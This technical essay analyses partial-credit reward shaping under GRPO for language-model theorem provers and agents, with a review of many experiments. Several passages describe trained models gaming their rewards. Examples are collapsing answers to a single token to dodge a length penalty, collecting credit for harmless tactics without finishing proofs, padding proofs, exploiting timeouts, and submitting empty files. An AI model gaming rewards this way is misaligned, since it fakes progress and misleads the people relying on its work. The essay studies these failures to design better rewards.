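He and colleagues tested whether GRPO makes rare proofs more likely. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on example proofs. They trained it for one pass over the 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and kept 200 others for testing. An accepted proof earned 1 and everything else earned 0, with no partial credit.

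On the test theorems, GRPO clearly improved pass@1 through pass@16. The gain shrank with more attempts, and at the largest attempt counts, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original. It had become more reliable on theorems it could already prove and less likely to prove the others.

To find out why, He and colleagues examined the accepted proofs from the first 800 training theorems. They ranked the 32 attempts at each theorem by their probability under the original model, then checked whether training had made each accepted proof more likely. Training had usually made the most probable proofs more likely, but almost never the least probable ones. They call this rank bias. Since the GRPO objective does not favor common proofs, they suspect the bias comes from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters.

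Their remedy is an unlikeliness reward, which pays less for the more common proofs. With G attempts at a theorem, ranked from most to least probable, an accepted proof earns

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G

A correct proof earns about 0.75 if it is the most common attempt in its group and 1 if it is the rarest, while a failed attempt still earns 0. He et al. leave out every group in which all or none of the attempts succeed, so the model never learns from this adjustment alone.

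A second remedy is to update the model several times on the same batch. The first updates push common proofs up to GRPO's limit, so later updates can affect only rarer proofs. The table shows how many training theorems each version proved at least once. Every version with a remedy also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model.

| Training | Theorems proved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|
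| None | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Three updates per batch | 8,006 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The model saw each theorem only once and made its 32 attempts before training on them, so the improvement reflects what it had learned from other theorems. The improvement is modest. The best version proved 358 more theorems than the untrained model but still missed 1,535. On the test theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved pass@N for large N but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The stronger drift penalty by itself prevented the decline at large N but improved little on the original model.

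He and colleagues then trained the best version on a larger and harder set of 11,000 theorems. On their own test theorems, it reached 88.8% in 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the original model and 87.5% for DeepSeek's version trained with GRPO. On miniF2F, it scored 50.6%, compared with 49.2% for the original and 51.2% for DeepSeek's version. Its advantage over DeepSeek's version was small on familiar kinds of problem and absent on miniF2F.

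They also reproduced the effect in a simple artificial task, where a small network chooses one of 128 actions and any action that scores above a threshold counts as correct. They trained the network with a low threshold and tested it with higher ones, which fewer actions met. Pass@N improved at the training difficulty. At the highest threshold, pass@32 fell almost to the level of random guessing, but adding the unlikeliness reward raised it significantly. Training on easy problems had made the network concentrate on a few actions and lose others that it needed for harder problems.

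The main experiment gave no reward for partial progress, so partial credit cannot explain why training neglected rare proofs. In a run that also offered partial credit, a theorem with p = 0.01 could face two problems. The safer policy would earn more on average, and training might barely reinforce the rare accepted proof even when it was sampled. The unlikeliness reward addresses only the second problem, because it changes the reward for accepted proofs and leaves the incentive to stop early in place. It would even strengthen that incentive slightly, since with a partial credit of 0.2, reducing the reward for a proof from 1 to 0.75 raises the break-even probability from 0.2 to 0.27.

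## Does a larger reward for a finished proof solve the problem?

If paying less for a proof raises the break-even probability, paying more lowers it. Rearranging the break-even formula shows how large R has to be for proof-seeking to have the higher expected return:

R > (A − f) / p + f − s

If p is above zero and partial credit has an upper limit, the right-hand side is finite, so some R is large enough. For a false statement, p = 0, so no R is large enough.

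With A = 0.2 and s = f = 0, the condition is R > 0.2 / p. The last column of the table gives the chance that eight independent proof-seeking attempts all fail.

| p | R needed | Chance that all 8 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 200 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 99.9% |

A developer who set R to 2,000 based on the second column would probably see little benefit on the theorems that need the largest R. The model almost never receives R on those theorems, and when it does, GRPO's rescaling of the rewards removes most of the increase.

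### A reward that no attempt has earned

If every attempt in a group fails, none receives R, the reward for a finished proof, so the update is the same whether R is 1 or a million. Hu and colleagues calculate that doubling the group to 16 attempts still leaves 44% of groups without a success when each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.05. They trained with 24 attempts per task, which leaves 29% of groups without a success at p = 0.05 and 79% at p = 0.01.

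These figures apply when every attempt tries to finish the proof. If half of the eight attempts aim for partial credit instead, only four can succeed, and the share of all-fail groups at p = 0.05 rises from 66% to 81%.

At p = 0.01, about one group in 13 contains a proof. In the other twelve, rewards differ only in partial credit, so those updates train the model to earn more of it. A very large R could in principle outweigh all twelve updates when a proof appears, but only if the model is still attempting proofs by then.

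The earlier model of practice does not show this problem because it changes q according to pR − A, which credits the proof-seeking policy with a small fraction of R in every round. With p = 0.05 and R = 10, q would rise from the start under that rule, but a real run gets none of the reward of 10 until an attempt succeeds.

### How GRPO removes the size of a reward

GRPO gives each attempt this advantage:

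advantage = (r − m) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the attempt's total reward, m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

In an all-fail group, let attempt i earn partial credit w × cᵢ, where cᵢ is its score before weighting and w is the weight. The group's average is w times the average score c̄, and its standard deviation is w times the standard deviation of the scores, σ_c. So

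advantage = w(cᵢ − c̄) / (wσ_c + ε) = (cᵢ − c̄) / (σ_c + ε/w)

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by w, and the weight now appears only in ε/w. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same expression for groups in which every attempt gives the most common answer, and the algebra is identical when every attempt fails. They use ε = 0.000001. If half of the attempts score 1 and half score 0, then σ_c = 0.5, and the attempts with credit have these advantages:

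| Weight w | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 0.00002 | 0.91 |
| 0.000002 | 0.50 |

The developer has to make the partial credit 100,000 times smaller to halve its effect. When its weight w is 0, every attempt has the same reward and the effect disappears, so the effect depends much more on whether w is zero than on how large it is.

This cancellation happens only when partial credit accounts for most of the spread in rewards. If the developer also penalizes long attempts, for instance, and the penalties vary much more than the credit, they determine σ and the credit has little influence. Changing the weight has a gradual effect only when the penalties and the credit vary by similar amounts.

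R cancels in much the same way in groups that contain a proof. Suppose one attempt in eight earns R and the others earn 0. The average is R/8, so the proof is 7R/8 above it. The standard deviation is

σ = R × √(1/8 × 7/8) = R√7 / 8

and the proof's advantage is therefore (7R/8) / (R√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65, for any R. Each failure gets about −0.38. In a group of G attempts, the single success gets √(G − 1). Some software uses a slightly different definition of the standard deviation, which gives 2.47 for eight attempts.

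With partial credit, the result depends on R, but only slightly. In the next table, one attempt succeeds, four receive partial credit of 0.2 each, and three receive nothing.

| R | Advantage of the proof | Of a credit-collecting attempt | Of a failed attempt at a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.52 | −0.08 | −0.73 |
| 5 | 2.64 | −0.32 | −0.45 |
| 20 | 2.65 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| 100 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

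Raising R from 1 to 100 increases the proof's advantage by about 5%. It also helps failed attempts at a proof, which have a much lower advantage than safe attempts at partial credit when R = 1 but a practically equal one when R = 100. This happens only in groups that contain a proof.

Suppose four of the eight attempts always collect partial credit and the other four seek a proof. In an all-fail group, each credit-collecting attempt has an advantage of +1, for a total of +4. In a group with one proof, the total for those four attempts is −0.33 if R = 1 and approaches −1.51 as R grows. At p = 0.05, all-fail groups are so common that this total averages +3.18 per group when R = 1 and still averages +2.97 with an unlimited R.

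Based on expected return, any R above 4 should have been enough at that p. The next table compares the two break-even points. The third column gives the value of p above which GRPO's updates favor proof-seeking on average.

| R | p* from expected return | Break-even p under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

When p is below about 0.25, no R makes the average update favor seeking proofs in this example. Larger groups help because fewer of them fail completely. With 32 attempts, half of them seeking a proof, the threshold falls to about 0.1. The exact values depend on the even split, and the calculation treats all attempts as equally long. With other proportions, partial credit would still have its full effect in every group where all attempts fail, and a proof would still have a capped effect in the few groups that contain one.

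### Shrinking the partial credit in trained models

Multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change p*, and it changes the advantages only through ε. Dividing the partial credit by ten is therefore equivalent to multiplying R by ten, so a developer can test a larger R by reducing the partial credit.

Wang ran a close version of this test in the ALFWorld experiments, setting the weight on the prediction reward to 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. The smallest weight corresponds to raising the completion reward from 10 to 100 at the original weight, except that a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions stayed fixed. Wang had recorded a prediction beforehand that the weight would make no difference. By the end of all three runs, the model completed at most 1% of tasks.

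This is because the largest advantages in all-fail groups were between 7 and 9 at every weight, with no trend, compared with about 0.1 when Wang did not divide by the standard deviation. Advantages could exceed 2.65 because Wang's software compared individual steps. Four attempts of 50 steps each give 200 values, one of which can have an advantage of up to about 14.

Larger groups did not prevent the collapse. With 4, 8 and 16 attempts per group, the success rate reached zero at training steps 85, 135 and 80, respectively. Wang kept the total number of attempts constant, so a larger group meant fewer different tasks in each batch. In the run with groups of eight, the share of groups in which every attempt failed rose to 100% as the success rate reached zero.

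Another variant gradually lowered the weight of the prediction reward toward zero during training. The success rate was already falling when the weight was still about 0.07, and it did not recover after the weight became negligible. A faster schedule that removed the reward while the model was still improving worked better than making the reward small, but the final success rate was 40.1%, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward.

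A control experiment replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of similar variance. The model still completed 23.4% of tasks, so the magnified noise hurt training but did not reduce completion to zero. The outcomes differed because the model could raise its prediction score by behaving predictably but could not influence the random numbers. Similarly, a model can reliably earn credit for valid tactics by taking harmless steps.

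Wang repeated the test on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the final reward is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a purchase matches the request. In the version with 1,000 products, the success rate was 60.4% without the prediction reward and 1.0% with it. In the version with 1.18 million products, the rates were 29.2% and 0.5%. In the larger version, the model with the prediction reward did about as well as the one without it for about 60 training steps, then collapsed. Because WebShop gives graded scores, attempts in a group can earn different task rewards even when none succeeds. Wang attributes the failure to groups whose task scores were so close together that the prediction reward caused most of the differences in total reward.

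A similar failure occurs on ordinary mathematics problems. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, a model earned 1 for a correct answer and lost up to w for length, with the full deduction for any response of at least 512 characters. Giving up with a one-word wrong answer costs almost nothing, so A is about 0. If a serious attempt always costs w, whether or not the answer is right, then s = f = −w, and

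p* = (0 + w) / (1 − w + w) = w

The model had 1.5 billion parameters and began with about 71.5% correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That is above the break-even probability at all three weights in the experiment. After 40 training steps, its accuracy was:

| Weight w | p* | Standard GRPO | All-fail and all-correct groups excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.5% | 76.4% |
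| 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.0% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 73.6% |

At w = 0.5, the average response shrank to a single token. By the calculation above, the model started with an average reward of about 0.715 − 0.5 = 0.215 and ended near 0, so training lowered the expected return it was supposed to raise. Low success on some problems doesn't explain this, because a model that gave up only on the problems it rarely solved would have kept most of its correct answers.

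Only the results at w = 0.3 are averaged over four runs per method. However, the same failure appeared in single runs on MATH, a harder set, where models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both fell to zero within 20 to 30 steps. On GSM8K, the larger model started at 91.3%, and at most one group in 32 failed completely, so the length penalty could have dominated in only a few groups.

The outcome also depended on what the additional reward encouraged. In one variant, the longest wrong answers scored best, and in another, wrong answers scored better if they included the expected answer marker. Neither caused a collapse in a single 40-step run with standard GRPO, and accuracy ended at 73.6% and 74.5%, respectively. An answer can still be right if it is padded or correctly formatted, but not if it is cut short. A prover that stops after two harmless tactics is therefore closer to the case that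 collapsed than to these two variants, which are more like the format reward used by Ji and colleagues.

Magnified rewards can also be harmless. Gwak and Ritter trained small models on competition problems without telling them the correct answers. An attempt earned 1 if it agreed with the most common answer in its group and −1 otherwise. Gwak and Ritter then adjusted the rewards of agreeing attempts by at most 0.05 to favor certain patterns in the model's confidence, so these attempts always scored at least 0.95, far above any that disagreed.

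In groups where every attempt agreed, this small adjustment became the whole training signal and produced advantages of ordinary size, but there was no collapse. On average, the trained models did slightly better than models trained by the same method without the adjustment, although the 95% confidence interval for the gain includes zero. Gwak and Ritter also note that the weight does not cancel in mixed groups, where the larger difference between agreeing and disagreeing contributes to the standard deviation. A developer who keeps every good outcome above every bad one therefore still knows little about how strongly GRPO will act on a small reward.

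### Leaving out the division

The simplest change is to subtract the average and stop there, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does:

advantage = r − m

The advantages now depend on the sizes of the rewards. In a group with no finished proof, where half of the attempts earn 0.2 and the rest earn nothing, the advantages are ±0.1. Reducing the credit to 0.002 reduces the advantages to ±0.001. In the earlier group with one proof, four attempts with partial credit and three that earn nothing, the proof's advantage is 0.775 when R = 1 and 17.4 when R = 20.

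These mean-only advantages also restore the original break-even point. With four attempts of each kind, the credit-collecting attempts have an average total of

0.4 − 2pR

per group. This is zero when pR = 0.2, exactly where the two policies have equal expected return. At p = 0.05, an R above 4 makes the average update favor proof-seeking, which no R could do with the division in place.

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* gives a similar calculation for its length penalty. Removing the division shrinks the advantages in a typical all-fail group from about ±1.4 to ±0.12, while those in a mixed group are about ±0.7. The advantages in the mixed group are then about six times as large, which was evidently enough for training to favor correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at 71.8% on GSM8K without group filtering. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 67.5% on MATH under conditions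 where standard GRPO had reduced its accuracy to zero. Each figure comes from one run.

Mean-only advantages, which had prevented the collapse Wang saw on ALFWorld, also worked on the smaller version of WebShop. They brought the success rate from 1.0% back to 59.4%, close to the 60.4% without the prediction reward. When Wang retested the final mean-only ALFWorld models on 140 tasks, the one trained with the prediction reward completed 52.9%, and the one trained without it completed 57.9%. The difference is within the margin of error, but it gives no sign that the prediction reward helped. Mean-only advantages made the reward harmless, but developers add partial credit hoping to improve results.

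Excluding all-fail groups also prevents the collapse, as the GSM8K table shows, and doesn't require removing the division. But when training a prover, this would discard most of the groups on the hardest theorems, whatever the size of R.

### What a large R costs in variance

With mean-only advantages, the developer can make R as large as they like, but rare large rewards make the updates noisy. Suppose the alternative is a guaranteed credit of 0.2, and a proof-seeking attempt earns R with probability p = 0.01 and nothing otherwise. The attempt's average return is then 0.01R, with a standard deviation of about 0.1R.

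The next table shows how many proof-seeking attempts are needed for their average lead over the credit-collecting policy to reach twice its standard error, the typical error in an average over that many attempts. This is a common rough test of whether a difference is due to chance.

| R | Average lead of proof-seeking | Standard deviation | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 9,900 |
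| 40 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 620 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 99.5 | 410 |

Raising R from 25 to 100 helps a great deal because the two policies are nearly tied at 25. Raising it further helps less, and no R brings the number of attempts needed below about 400. The lead and the noise both grow in proportion to R, so their ratio levels off. The model finds about four proofs in 400 attempts, and it cannot learn reliably from many fewer, however large the reward for each.

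A larger reward also makes the updates very uneven. With R = 1,000, a single proof in a group of eight has an advantage of about 875, and each of the other attempts has about −125. In an all-fail group, the advantages are still ±0.1. A step size that suits the all-fail groups would let a single proof change the model drastically, perhaps damaging what it can already do, while a step size small enough for the proof would leave the all-fail groups with almost no effect.

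Many optimizers adapt to the typical size of recent updates, so they can still work well if every reward is a thousand times larger. They work less well when only one group in a hundred has rewards that large. Developers can limit the largest updates, but this also removes part of the effect they wanted from a large R. Dividing by each group's standard deviation avoids these swings in update size, but it also magnifies small differences in groups where every attempt fails.

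### How Atari agents handled large rewards

Researchers who trained agents on Atari games ran into this conflict a decade earlier. DQN, which learned many different games with the same settings, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, but DQN counted it as 1. The agent therefore learned to collect rewards often instead of maximizing their total. Clipping happened to work well for most Atari games, but it changes the objective and can lead to different behavior.

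Clipping would defeat the purpose of a large R in a prover. A limit of 1 would reduce a proof's reward of 2,000 to 1 but leave a partial credit of 0.2 unchanged. A model that earned that credit on six separate steps would collect 1.2, more than a model that finished the proof and earned nothing else.

DQN's designers had a reason to clip rewards. The network learned to predict future reward, and larger predictions require larger updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that doubling the size of the target values doubles the update to the network's last layer and quadruples the updates to the layers before it. Updates to those earlier layers depend on both the error and the last layer's weights, and each grows with the target. Raising R from 1 to 20 could therefore make some updates 400 times larger. This applies to methods that train such a prediction network alongside the policy, which GRPO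 doesn't do.

Their alternative, Pop-Art, keeps the true rewards but rescales the values the network has to predict. It tracks a running average and standard deviation of those values, and whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions stay the same on the original scale. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tested the method with a single agent that learned all 57 games at once. The figures are median scores as a percentage of human performance.

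| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | About 60% | Close to 0% |
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

Large raw rewards almost completely prevented the ordinary agent from learning, but rescaling them let it learn. Most later Atari agents used a different method. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers came to prefer a function that compresses large values without cutting them off, and Agent57, then the leading system, used it. After compression, a reward of 2,000 still counts for more than a reward of 20, but less than 100 times as much.

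Pop-Art and GRPO both divide by a standard deviation, so they both limit how far a rare reward can stand out. If the newest value has a share β in the running average, Pop-Art's rescaled value cannot exceed

√((1 − β) / β)

With β = 1/8, this limit is √7, or about 2.65, the same value that a lone success gets in a group of eight. But Pop-Art averages over a long history, and with β = 0.0001, as in one example from van Hasselt and colleagues, the limit is about 100. The reward for a success can therefore remain far larger than the ordinary rewards around it, and a run of failures doesn't immediately magnify the small differences in reward among those failures.

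GRPO could use a broader average as well. Suppose a batch contains 256 attempts at 32 theorems, with three proofs, 126 attempts that earn a credit of 0.2, and 127 that earn nothing. Each reward is still compared with its own group's average, but the divisor is the standard deviation of the whole batch:

| R | Advantage of the proof | Advantage of credit in an all-fail group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.72 |
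| 20 | 8.1 | 0.05 |

Here a larger R reduces the influence of partial credit in groups without a proof, as the developer intended, and the proof's own advantage stays moderate. This works only if the batch contains at least one proof. If all 256 attempts fail, the weight on partial credit cancels just as it does within a group, so the batch should include some theorems that the model can already prove.

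Wang tried several algorithms with different kinds of rescaling, mostly in single runs. Another method that divides by the standard deviation within groups collapsed like GRPO. Three methods that do not divide this way, including one that rescales over the whole batch, avoided the collapse. The whole-batch method completed 48.4% of tasks with the prediction reward and 55.2% without it, so the additional reward may still have lowered the completion rate.

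## What have experiments shown?

The simplest way to test the argument so far would be to train one prover twice on the same theorems, once with only the kernel-verified reward and once with partial credit added. If adding partial credit trains the model to pursue it instead of finishing proofs, partial credit per attempt should rise in the second run while the number of accepted proofs falls, or at least stops increasing while it keeps increasing in the first run.

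Accepted proofs could drop for other reasons, so the developer would also have to vary R, p or H. For the earlier example with a credit of 0.2, R = 1 and p* = 0.2, the argument predicts that:

- The model will stop finishing proofs of theorems it proves 5% of the time but not of those it proves 60% of the time, provided it can tell them apart.
- Raising R to 10 will prevent this if the algorithm only subtracts the group's average reward, but not under standard GRPO.
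- If the developer instead gives 0.02 for every valid tactic, raising H from 50 to 200 will make the problem worse.

No published experiment seems to have tested this on a theorem prover. The clearest collapse in any language model, which Wang saw on household tasks, happened far above break-even, so it is evidence about how GRPO handles small rewards, not about which policy has the higher return. Each of the other experiments is relevant to part of the argument.

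### Scoring every tactic in Lean

Kim and Yun come closest to testing this, because they trained a Lean prover with outcome rewards alone, with tactic scores alone, and with both. They started from STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, and used 10,000 examples from a collection of 3.26 million proofs. The prover made four attempts per theorem. In the combined version, every token gets the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome, and the first token of each tactic also gets that tactic's score minus the share of attempts that succeeded.

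They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which they first trained on 500,000 example proofs because its own attempts were too poor. The table shows the percentage of theorems proved within 64 attempts, with standard deviations. ProofNet's test set contains 186 problems from undergraduate textbooks.

| Starting model | Reward in training | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | No further training | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
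| STP-Lean | Outcome only | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| STP-Lean | Tactics only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 |
| STP-Lean | Both | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek | No further training | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 17.7 ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | Outcome only | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | Tactics only | 57.8 ± 1.0 | 17.6 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek | Both | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

The combined reward did best or tied for best among the three trained versions in every comparison, but the margins are small. For STP-Lean on miniF2F, its lead of 1.3 points over the outcome reward is about three problems. With 32 attempts, the lead was 1.4 points on miniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. The standard deviations probably come from repeated sampling, since the models without further training have them too. Results might vary more if the training itself were repeated.

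Training STP-Lean on tactic scores alone did not change its results on miniF2F. On ProofNet, it proved slightly fewer problems than before with 64 attempts and slightly more with 32. Kim and Yun say this training converged too early. The average tactic score leveled off, while it kept rising in the run that combined tactic scores with the outcome reward. They conclude that training on tactic scores needs the outcome reward to provide an overall goal.

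The scoring rule makes it unlikely that the model has settled for partial credit, although this looks a little like that. Failed proofs receive only penalties (−0.05 for a sound tactic, −0.1 from the first error on), while every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1, even in the version without a separate outcome reward.

Suppose a model finishes 30% of its proofs, and its failures average −0.07 per tactic. Its overall average, if the proofs are equally long, is

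0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.07) = 0.25

Removing every error from the model's failed proofs would raise the tactic score only to 0.265, while finishing another 10% of proofs would raise it to about 0.36. Because the score can hardly rise without more accepted proofs, the experiment could not have directly shown partial credit outweighing finished proofs. It tests whether information about errors helps a model learn, and this information seems to help a little when combined with the outcome reward.

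The scheme also lacks what caused the collapse Wang reported, because Kim and Yun divide only the outcome rewards, not the tactic scores, by their standard deviation.

### Penalties, time limits and sums

Kim and Yun varied the forgone credit, although they didn't describe it that way. They trained STP-Lean with three pairs of penalties, always combined with the outcome reward. The table also gives the break-even probability, calculated from the tactic scores alone, for a failed attempt with six tactics before the first error and four starting with the error.

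| Score before the error | Score from the error on | p* | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.019 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| −0.05 | −0.5 | 0.146 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.8 |

Raising p* from 0 to almost 15% did not clearly change the number of problems proved. This is compatible with the argument, which implies harm only on theorems where p is below p*. The training examples came from a collection of proofs, so the model could probably prove many of those theorems fairly often. The outcome reward also favored finished proofs. To test the prediction, Kim and Yun would have had to compare the penalties separately on theorems of different difficulty.

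The scoring does give an advantage to proofs that fail by timing out. A proof that takes Lean longer than 15 seconds to check scores 0 on every tactic, which is better than −0.05. By tactic scores alone, a policy that always wrote a very slow tactic would have A = 0, and with f = −0.07 the break-even probability would be 0.07 / 1.07, or 6.5%. Kim and Yun do not report that any model learned to do this. Average proof length stayed stable, but that doesn't rule it out, since a short script can also be slow.

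Kim and Yun also tried time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds, which is the closest any of these prover experiments comes to varying H. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs took longer, which left too few successes to learn from. But 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30. They suggest that a moderate limit steers the model toward short proofs that generalize better. A larger budget can therefore fail to help for reasons unrelated to partial credit, so an experiment on H would need a comparison run without partial credit at each budget.

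In another variant, they credited each tactic with its own score plus the scores of all later tactics in the attempt. Since every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1, a twenty-tactic proof then earns more than a five-tactic proof of the same theorem. Training became unstable, and the model proved 57.5% of miniF2F within 64 attempts, compared with 59.2% when each tactic received only its own score. This result agrees with the general argument against summing step scores, but it doesn't show that the model padded its proofs.

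Provers sometimes write padding without any reward for it. In an example printed by Kim and Yun, the original STP-Lean ends an attempt at a 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad problem with nine copies of `assumption`. The script chains them so that each runs only on goals left open by the previous tactics, but the line before them should already have closed the last goal. Rewarding every valid tactic would reinforce a habit that the model already has.

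### Bonuses that only accepted proofs can earn

Ji and colleagues tested three extra rewards against a plain reward for success or failure. One depended on the number of tactics, one favored powerful automated tactics, and one was the open-goal score described earlier. The model received them only when Lean accepted the proof. On the 244 problems of miniF2F, with 32 attempts each, the results were:

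| Training | Proved | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 154 |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% | 167 |
| With tactic-count reward | 69.2% | 169 |
| With automation reward | 68.0% | 166 |
| With open-goal reward | 67.2% | 164 |

Every failed attempt earns the same amount under these rewards, so A = f and p* is zero. The experiment therefore tests s, the extra reward that some successes earn over others. None of the three rewards made much difference, and Ji and colleagues write that they have not yet had favorable results with such detailed rewards.

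The tactic-count reward is also hard to interpret. The text describes fewer tactics as a sign of a better proof, but the printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favor longer proofs.

### Progress rewards on long computer tasks

Failed attempts could earn positive credit on Hu and colleagues' workspace tasks, unlike in the Lean experiments. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 264 of their easier tasks, either with only the reward for passing or with the progress reward added. They then tested it on 18 tasks in mathematics, machine learning and computing from a separate benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, with five attempts at each. Each test task has its own grader, which gives a score from 0 to 1.

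| Training of the 9-billion-parameter model | Mean score | Attempts that pass | Tasks passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Reward for passing only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| With progress reward | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |
| With progress reward, averaged over attempts | 0.28 | 6% | 6% |
| With current progress paid at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |

The third and fourth rows differ in the baseline that training subtracts. In the third, the algorithm compares each turn with the same turn in other attempts, and in the fourth it uses one average for whole attempts.

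Hu and colleagues' bound allows the progress reward to favor a less successful policy, but they observed no such reversal. The model trained with the progress reward passed slightly more often than the control, which was trained without it. They point out that they report strict pass rates, so any distortion would appear in the results.

This control is too weak to rule out a reversal. With 18 tasks, 6% is one task and 11% is two. Before training, the model passed one computing task on all five attempts and nothing else. The progress reward added one mathematics task. Because the model had almost no success on hard tasks to begin with, the experiment could hardly have detected a decline in its ability to finish them. Hu and colleagues also trained each version once and never tuned the weight of 0.25.

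In the last two rows, the mean score rises while the pass rate stays the same. This is only half of the pattern in question, because the pass rate didn't fall below the control, and a difference of one task would change the result.

The last row is the most relevant to H. The standard progress reward gives the model credit when its work advances and takes credit away when it destroys finished work. In this variant, the model instead received credit for its current progress score at every turn, even if nothing had changed. Hu and colleagues found that attempts became longer and that more of them ran out of space before the model submitted its work. Credit at every turn should have this effect, because it stops when the model submits. However, the algorithm credited each turn only with that turn's reward, so the model was not strictly maximizing the sum. A similar reward for the current state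 of a proof could lead a prover to delay its last tactic.

The progress reward cut the computing time for a training step from 16.7 GPU-hours to 9.0. Hu and colleagues discard any group whose attempts all earn the same reward and sample another, so when they reward only passing, they discard every group in which all attempts fail.

Larger models were also trained with the progress reward. The second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, consists of command-line tasks, and the figures are for the computing and mathematics subsets.

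| Model | Test | Attempts that pass, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | Agents' Last Exam, 18 tasks | 12% | 16% |
| 27 billion parameters | Terminal-Bench 3.0, 22 tasks | 9% | 14% |
| 27 billion parameters | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 18 tasks | 4% | 10% |
| 320 billion parameters | Terminal-Bench 3.0, 22 tasks | 20% | 27% |
| 320 billion parameters | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 18 tasks | 29% | 37% |

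These results are better evidence that training with partial credit can raise the rate of complete success, even from a low starting point. They don't show how much the partial credit contributed, because the table has no results for the same models trained without it. For the largest model, the share of tasks passed within five attempts rose by 5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and not at all on 4.0. Hu and colleagues conclude that training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

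The result applies to provers only if their partial credit is equally hard to earn without real progress. Hu and colleagues check that 14 ways of gaming the reward, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, all score zero. A reward for error-free tactics would fail this kind of check.

### The share of tests passed

Code generation resembles theorem proving in that a program checks whether the answer is right. Developers run the generated code on a set of tests and usually give a reward only if it passes all of them. They can instead reward the share of tests passed, one reason being that many problems otherwise give no signal. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that only about half of the tasks in one set of generated command-line tasks produced any differences in reward under pass-or-fail scoring.

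When the share of tests is the entire reward, a correct program earns 1 because it passes everything, and there is no separate bonus for being correct. In the terms of the break-even formula, R = 0 and s = 1. Take a problem with ten tests, where a slow but simple program passes the eight small ones and always runs out of time on the two large ones. A faster algorithm would pass all ten, but when the model gets it wrong, the program passes only three on average. Then A = 0.8, f = 0.3 and

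p* = (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.71

Trying the fast algorithm has the higher expected reward only if the model gets it right more than 71% of the time. Adding a reward of R = 1 for passing every test lowers this threshold to 29%, and a pass-or-fail reward lowers it to zero. A program can also pass some tests without solving the problem, as when one that always prints "yes" passes perhaps half the tests on a yes-or-no problem.

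*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares a pass-or-fail reward with one based on the share of tests passed, in controlled experiments using algorithms that, like GRPO, do not train a separate network to predict rewards. When no program in a group passes every test, the pass-or-fail reward produces no updates, while the share of tests produces updates that point in different directions and tend to cancel out, so the model makes little progress toward fully correct programs. The paper describes the share-of-tests reward as potentially helpful yet misleading and recommends rewards that fit the goal of full correctness more closely.

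A program that passes more tests isn't always a better starting point for a correct one. The slow program above passes eight tests, but no small correction makes it fast. A program with the right algorithm and one wrong index might pass only two, although changing a single character would fix it. Training on the share of tests passed pushes the model toward the slow program and away from the nearly correct one.

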